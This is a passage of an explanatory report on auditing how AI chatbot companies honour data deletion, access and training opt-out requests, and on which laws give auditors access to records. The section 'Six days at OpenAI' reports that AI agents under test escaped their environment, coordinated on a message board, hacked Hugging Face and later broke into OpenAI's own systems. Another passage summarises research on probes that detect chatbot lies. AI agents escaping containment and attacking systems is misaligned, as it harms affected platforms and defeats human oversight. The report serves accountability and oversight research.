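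### How much work requests make for companies

Companies complain more broadly that access requests take a lot of work, and that some people file them to gain leverage in a dispute or settlement. The Commission accepts part of this argument. Turki reports that the Commission expects the Digital Omnibus to save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, though that figure covers the whole package, not just access requests.

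Chatbots strengthen the companies' case. Anyone can now use one to write a long letter in a minute, citing every part of Article 15, and send it to twenty companies in an evening. A person at each company may then need hours to answer it. Companies can't reliably tell from the text whether a person or a chatbot wrote a letter, so it is hard to establish how common such letters are.

noyb replies that companies' failure to comply is the larger problem, and points to its own records, in which only about one request in six got a satisfactory reply, though they probably overstate the failure rate. The two complaints are also compatible, since a company can receive too many pointless letters and still answer the serious ones badly. But the remedy for abusive letters already exists in the Brillen Rottler test, while a user who gets no answer often has to wait years for a regulator.

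An audit adds little to a big company's workload. The popular websites that Gueorguieva and colleagues examined reported a median of about 20,700 requests a year. An audit with 300 requests, enough to put an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate, would add 1.4% to that. Even at an hour each, answering them would take one employee about two months. The same 300 requests could overwhelm a startup with five staff, so auditors have good reason to send small companies fewer requests and accept a less precise result.

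If companies begin to treat letters that look machine-written as abusive, people who need a chatbot's help to write a formal letter will suffer most. An auditor could test whether companies do this by randomly giving half the volunteers a chatbot's draft and asking the other half to write in their own words, then comparing how many in each group get their data.

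## What records an auditor would need, and which laws open them

Outside tests leave open many questions that only a company's own records can settle, but an auditor rarely needs all of them. An auditor who requests the fewest records needed to settle each question gives the company less to object to.

| Question that outside tests leave open | Least evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|
| Did the company erase the data everywhere it kept it? | Deletion logs covering live systems and backups, and permission to search those systems |
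| Is someone's copy of their data complete? | A list of every system that stores personal data, and a search of each one for the account |
| Did an opted-out chat enter a training dataset? | Dated records of the account's settings, linked to a list of the chats in each dataset |
| Did the company train on a particular web page? | A searchable index of the training data |
| Has the model memorized a passage? | The probabilities the model assigns to the passage and to matched alternatives |
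| Did unlearning remove a chat's influence? | The weights, the training data without the chat, and enough compute to train a comparison model |
| Did the company have a lawful reason to keep the data? | The court order or legal assessment it relied on |

Only two rows require access to a model. The others concern ordinary business records, which are much easier to inspect and can give definite answers. As Lin and colleagues point out, an auditor can verify deletion from a database by querying it, whereas tests of whether a model has unlearned something give only probabilities.

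### Checking a deletion from the inside

Suppose the woman with epilepsy deletes her chat on August 1, and the company promises to erase chats within 30 days. Her request should start a deletion job in every system that holds a copy, such as the chat database, the memory store and the server logs. A useful deletion log lists each job with the request number, the system, the time, the number of records removed and any errors. Companies usually let backups expire instead of editing them, so the log should also give the date the last backup containing the chat expires.

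An auditor with access to these records can check them in four steps:

1. Draw a random sample from the company's own list of deletion requests, including those that users made by clicking a button.
2. Check that each sampled request has a finished job for every system that stores chats.
3. Search those systems for the account or conversation number once the 30 days have passed.
4. Compare the expiry dates with the backups still in storage, and check whether engineers have restored an old backup since the deletion.

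An auditor needs to test deletion as well as read the deletion log. A deletion job that looks in the wrong place may find nothing and still report success, and a system that engineers forgot to include gets no job, so the log contains no error. The auditor can find such gaps by planting a unique phrase in a chat on a test account, searching all the company's storage for it, then deleting the chat and searching again. The first search is a positive control, which confirms that the method can find the phrase before deletion.

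In its guide for regulators, the Ada Lovelace Institute warns that a technical audit is not enough by itself, and that regulators also need evidence about a company's policies and processes. For deletion requests, the auditor would read the retention schedule and interview the engineers who run the deletion jobs. The engineers may know about copies that no document mentions, such as a dataset a colleague exported for an experiment.

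California's privacy regulator, the CPPA, requires businesses to keep records of rights requests and their responses for at least 24 months, including the dates and the grounds for any refusal. These records are enough to check procedural compliance, but a business can meet the requirement without recording whether any deletion job ran.

### Tracing an opt-out into a dataset

To check a training opt-out, the auditor needs three records that the company can match by account number. The first is a dated history of the account's training setting, because the current setting doesn't show what the user had chosen when they wrote a particular chat. The second is the manifest, which lists the conversations in each training dataset. The third is a record of exceptions to the opt-out, such as feedback clicks.

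Suppose a dataset contains 2 million conversations, and 9,000 of them come from accounts that had opted out by the time engineers built it. Users wrote 8,200 of these before they opted out, and the company had promised to exclude only later chats. Another 700 have a feedback click. The remaining 100 appear to break the promise, and the auditor can ask the company to explain each one. They make up 0.005% of the dataset, so a canary test from outside would almost certainly miss the problem.

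The check becomes harder if the company strips account numbers from chats before building the dataset. This protects users but removes the link the auditor needs. The company could instead replace each account number with a substitute ID that only a separate team can trace back to the account. If it has not done so, the auditor can read the source code of the filter that excludes opted-out chats and test whether it catches planted examples. That shows whether the filter works now, but it is weak evidence about a dataset built last year.

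### When more queries can replace access

Debates about AI audits usually focus on how much of a model the auditor may see. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) also considers the number of queries the auditor can make and the computing power available to analyze the answers.

They simulated an auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to do an audit task. They varied how much of the model the probe could see, from only its final answer to its hidden layers, the intermediate steps of its calculation. They also varied the number of queries and the size of the probe, ran every combination 64 times, and mapped which combinations performed equally well. If a probe with little access and many queries does as well as one with more access and fewer queries, an auditor can substitute one for the other.

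| Task | What the probe had to determine | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | How far a classifier's average predictions differ between two groups | Queries and compute |
| Manipulation | Whether the developer reported the model's real answer or its answer to a different input | Access |
| Lie detection | Whether a chatbot's reply was a lie | Access to one hidden layer |

In the fairness task, a large probe with 100 queries gave accurate estimates from the model's final answers alone. In the lie detection task, more queries could partly replace access to hidden layers. The average AUC was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, close to the 0.92 reached with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. With both 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, it rose to 0.98. In the manipulation task, probes given only yes-or-no answers stayed at 0.50, the level of guessing, regardless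 of the number of queries.

These results come from a narrow set of tests. The fairness and manipulation tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs each. The lie detection probes performed much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data, with average AUC falling from 0.99 to 0.67 even with full access.

All three tasks test how a model behaves, and none concerns a rights request. The researchers could score the probes because they knew the right answer for every example. Whether a company has erased a chat depends on what remains in its storage, and no number of questions to the model will reveal a forgotten backup. The method could still help with canary tests, where planting more strings may compensate for not seeing a model's probabilities. Goyal and colleagues suggest extending the method to logs, internal documentation and training data, which would bring it closer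 to an audit of rights requests.

The manipulation result is the closest to the problem of checking a deletion, because a company's confirmation is also an answer without supporting evidence. Sending 1,000 deletion requests instead of 10 only gives the auditor more unsupported confirmations.

### Six days at OpenAI

Even an auditor with generous access can answer only the questions within the agreed scope. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They add that the incident did not have to be reported under SB 53, California's AI safety law, which requires reports only of narrowly defined "critical safety incidents".

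METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of an outside investigation at OpenAI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They had seven agreed questions about the agents' behavior from June 26 to July 13, a period OpenAI had set. They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems directly, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

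Within that scope, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. But the agreed questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had gone, or whether the company's planned fixes were adequate. Agents also broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure after July 13, outside the period covered.

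How OpenAI selected the data also mattered. The researchers first worked with about 285 transcripts of agents' activity, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They reported that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back. For the last visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, which the researchers estimated covered a little over 90% of the board's activity that week. They substantially revised their report after each return visit. If OpenAI had kept to the two days it first planned, they would have had only the smaller set.

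An audit of deletion requests on similar terms could correctly conclude that a company erases chats from its main database within 30 days, without checking the memory store, the backups or the training data. A headline saying that independent auditors had confirmed the company's deletions would then be misleading. Auditors should therefore publish which systems and dates they covered, who chose the sample, and what they asked for but did not get.

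METR has since called for investigators to have much deeper access in such investigations, so that they can run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI granted access voluntarily, but an auditor who cannot rely on a company's goodwill needs a legal right to it.

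### Which laws give access

| Law | Who gets access | Does it reach users' rights requests? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 58 | Data protection authorities | Yes |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Approved researchers | Possibly, for ChatGPT's search function from January 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 92 | The European Commission and experts it appoints | No, but it reaches website owners' copyright opt-outs |
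| CCPA | California's privacy agency | Yes, but not purely voluntary training opt-outs |
| Delete Act | Independent auditors, from 2028 | Only requests to data brokers |
| Court discovery | The parties to a lawsuit | Only if the case raises the issue |

The GDPR grants the broadest investigative powers. Under Article 58, a data protection authority can order a company to provide any information the authority needs, audit the company, and access all the personal data involved. It can also enter the company's premises, subject to national procedural rules. If it finds that a company ignored a request, it can order the company to comply. These powers could give access to nearly every record in the table of evidence above, although retraining a large model for comparison would probably be too expensive for any authority.

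Auditors can't use these powers themselves, but they can ask an authority to do so. Article 80 lets people authorize a nonprofit such as noyb to complain on their behalf, and lets EU countries allow such groups to complain without anyone's authorization. Representing someone doesn't entitle the group to see the company's records, and the authority decides how far to investigate. Complaints can take years, as those against OpenAI in Poland and Austria show. A complaint probably has a better chance if it names the record that would settle it, such as the deletion log for a particular account and date, than if it asks for a general investigation of the company.

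### Researcher access under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms and search engines in the EU, with the strictest duties for those with at least 45 million monthly users there. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine in that group, and it must comply by January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT was the first generative AI service to be designated, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

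*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, explains that Article 40 of the DSA lets researchers ask a company directly for data that is already public or apply to the regulator for non-public data. Public data is of little use here because nobody publishes deletion logs. To get non-public data, researchers must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, and be studying "systemic risks" in the EU or how well the company reduces them.

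These risks include harm to fundamental rights, and the protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU. A researcher could therefore argue that failing to delete millions of people's chats is a systemic risk. A study of how the company handled 50 requests would be much harder to justify. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives examples of data that researchers can request, such as users' engagement histories, results of product tests and records of content moderation. None of the examples concerns rights requests, but the Commission says the kinds of data may change. It also leaves judgments about GDPR compliance to data protection authorities, so researchers could only document problems.

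It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that it rests on the search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations never use that function. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. If the Commission disagrees, researchers may have no way to get the records of ordinary chats, where most rights requests would arise.

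AlgorithmWatch, a German nonprofit, is already using this kind of access to investigate whether the AI summaries in Google's search results take readers away from news sites, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine. It can therefore be used to study AI products, but nobody appears to have used it to check how companies handle users' rights requests.

### The AI Act

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can appoint independent experts and request access to a model through developer interfaces or other technical means, including source code (European Commission, *Article 92*). A draft of the detailed rules also mentioned model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model (Digital Watch, *European Commission consultation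 closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*).

This access could be enough to test a model for memorized text, but the Commission can use it only to check compliance with the AI Act or to investigate systemic risks. Since the act covers copyright opt-outs, evaluators could examine whether a company trained on pages whose owners had refused permission. The act gives chatbot users no right to see or delete their chats, so a user whose deletion request failed would have to go to a data protection authority.

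The Commission also has limited capacity. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### California's agency and the broker audits

CalPrivacy, California's privacy agency, can audit any business covered by the CCPA, with or without notice, and can issue a subpoena or seek a warrant if the business doesn't cooperate. It does not have to suspect a violation if the business's use of data poses a significant risk to privacy. These powers would let it inspect how an AI company handles access and deletion requests. A broken promise about a voluntary training opt-out is more naturally a case for the FTC.

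The Delete Act, the law behind the DROP deletion platform, goes further for data brokers. From January 2028, an independent third party must audit every registered broker every three years. The broker must give the agency the report within five business days of a written request, but need not publish it. Such an auditor could compare deletion requests with the broker's database and find out whether a "record not found" response was true, which nobody can do from outside.

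Most chatbot companies are not covered by these audits because they are not data brokers. A data broker sells the personal data of people with whom it has no direct relationship. A company that trains its own model on its own users' chats meets neither condition. An AI company that has scraped the web has no direct relationship with many of the people whose data it holds, but it would count as a broker only if it also sold that data.

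### Evidence from lawsuits

In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents, data and testimony from the other. This process, called discovery, can reach records that companies show to almost nobody else. Much of what the public knows about how OpenAI deletes chats came from discovery in the publishers' case against the company.

Discovery in a lawsuit covers only what is relevant to the claims, and protective orders often prevent lawyers from sharing what they find. Californians also can't sue a company under the CCPA for ignoring a deletion request, since the act allows private lawsuits only over certain data breaches. A user could instead claim that the company broke a contract or deceived its customers, but would need to persuade a court that the claim is plausible before discovery begins.

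Most European courts do not allow equally broad discovery, but an EU directive on collective lawsuits provides a narrower form. It lets approved organizations, including noyb, sue over GDPR violations that harm consumers as a group. If an organization presents the evidence it can reasonably get and shows that the company holds more, the court can order the company to disclose the rest. The results of an outsider audit could serve as the organization's initial evidence.

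### What investigators found at Everalbum and Amazon

The FTC can compel a company to provide documents and testimony before deciding whether to sue. Two of its cases include allegations that users would have found very hard to prove on their own.

Everalbum, which ran the photo storage app Ever, told users that deactivating their accounts would delete their photos and videos. In January 2021, the FTC alleged that the company had not deleted any deactivated user's files until at least October 2019. It had also used faces from users' photos to develop facial recognition technology. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the deactivated users' files and the models and algorithms it had built with users' photos.

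An outsider could conceivably have caught this by deactivating an account and then requesting a copy of its data. This test would have failed if the company had replied that it couldn't find a closed account. An auditor with access to the company's storage would have found the retained files in minutes.

In May 2023, the US government alleged that when parents asked Amazon to delete their children's Alexa voice recordings, the company failed to remove the written transcripts from all its databases. The government also alleged that Amazon kept some location data users had asked it to delete. According to the FTC, Amazon used the data it had wrongly kept to improve Alexa. Amazon disputed the allegations but agreed to pay $25 million.

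A parent who checked the app would have seen the recording disappear. But a separate record made from it remained elsewhere, much like the memory notes that a chatbot makes from a conversation. To catch such a failure, an auditor needs a list of every system that holds anything derived from the original, and each system's deletion log.

Both companies settled, so no court tested the allegations. The FTC chose which companies to pursue, so the two cases don't show how common the alleged conduct is at other companies.

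### Protecting trade secrets and other users

Companies have reason to resist sharing their training data indexes, which would show competitors how they build their models, and their weights, which are among their most valuable property. Deletion logs and account settings reveal much less, so the trade-secret objection is weakest for the records that would be enough to check most rights requests.

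EU law mostly treats trade secrets as a reason to control access rather than a reason to refuse it. In the DSA rules, the European Commission says that commercial considerations can justify stricter conditions but do not automatically justify refusal. A regulator can require researchers to work in a secure processing environment, where they can analyze the data without taking it away. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company claiming trade secrets in response to a GDPR access request must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides what the person may see.

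If the company runs the secure room, it may be able to see what the auditors search for, and it controls the machines they work on. In November 2024, lawyers for the publishers suing OpenAI told the court that its engineers had erased search results the lawyers had saved on a machine set up for inspecting training data. The lawyers did not accuse OpenAI of doing it on purpose, and OpenAI blamed a change that the publishers had requested. The DSA rules allow a third party to run the room instead, though the company would still supply the data.

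Protecting other users' privacy is harder, because an audit of deletion may expose chats that people wanted nobody to read. Auditors can avoid most of this exposure by working with conversation numbers and dates, which are all they need to match opt-outs with a training dataset. Where they have to read text, they can use seeded accounts or chats from volunteers who agree to be read. In the *New York Times* case, the court ordered OpenAI to preserve deleted chats as evidence. Auditors should avoid asking for this, since it would defeat the deletion requests they are checking.

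### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a company for work or access may soften its findings. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, apart from about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. But its researchers acknowledge worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected judgment calls in drafting and redacting the report, though they stand by their conclusions. Their disclosure is useful because the same pressure probably affects auditors who don't mention it.

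Rules on independence can reduce this pressure. The DSA requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for a yearly audit of their compliance with it. The auditor can't receive a fee that depends on the result, do related consulting for the company in the year before or after, or audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. But the company still chooses the auditor, so an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

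A regulator can remove that incentive by appointing the auditors itself, as the Commission can under the AI Act. It then needs enough money and experts, and many people who understand these systems have worked for AI companies or hope to. Goyal and colleagues describe a wider trade-off between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and many independent auditors with little access. For rights requests, combining the two approaches seems best. Outsiders can send many requests and find suspicious cases, which a small team with legal powers can then look up in the company's records.

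### Proofs that reveal no data

Cryptography could let a company prove something about its records without showing them to anyone. Goyal and colleagues cite proposals for audits that would reveal neither the data nor the model. A simple version for training opt-outs would use hashes, the kind of code that DROP uses to match records:

1. The company calculates a hash of the number of every conversation in a training dataset and sorts the hashes.
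2. It combines them in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single hash remains. It publishes this "root" before training starts.
3. To prove that the woman's conversation is not in the dataset, it shows the two neighboring hashes between which hers would fall, along with the hashes that connect them to the root.

Changing any entry would change the root, so the company can't edit the list afterwards without detection. A list of about a billion conversations has 30 levels (2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion), so the proof needs two paths of 30 hashes. At 32 bytes per hash, that is less than two kilobytes. The woman's app could check the proof automatically, and she would learn nothing about other people's chats beyond two codes.

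But the proof covers only the company's published list. A dishonest company could leave her conversation off the list and still train on it, or list a copy of it under a new number. To rule this out, the company would have to prove that it trained on exactly the listed data. Researchers have produced such proofs for small models, but they take far more computing power than the training itself, so they aren't yet practical for large chatbots.

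Cryptography is even less useful for proving deletion. A company can use it to prove that a conversation is missing from a particular list, but not that no other copy exists, since copying a file leaves no mark on the original. Someone still has to find out which systems the company runs and search them.
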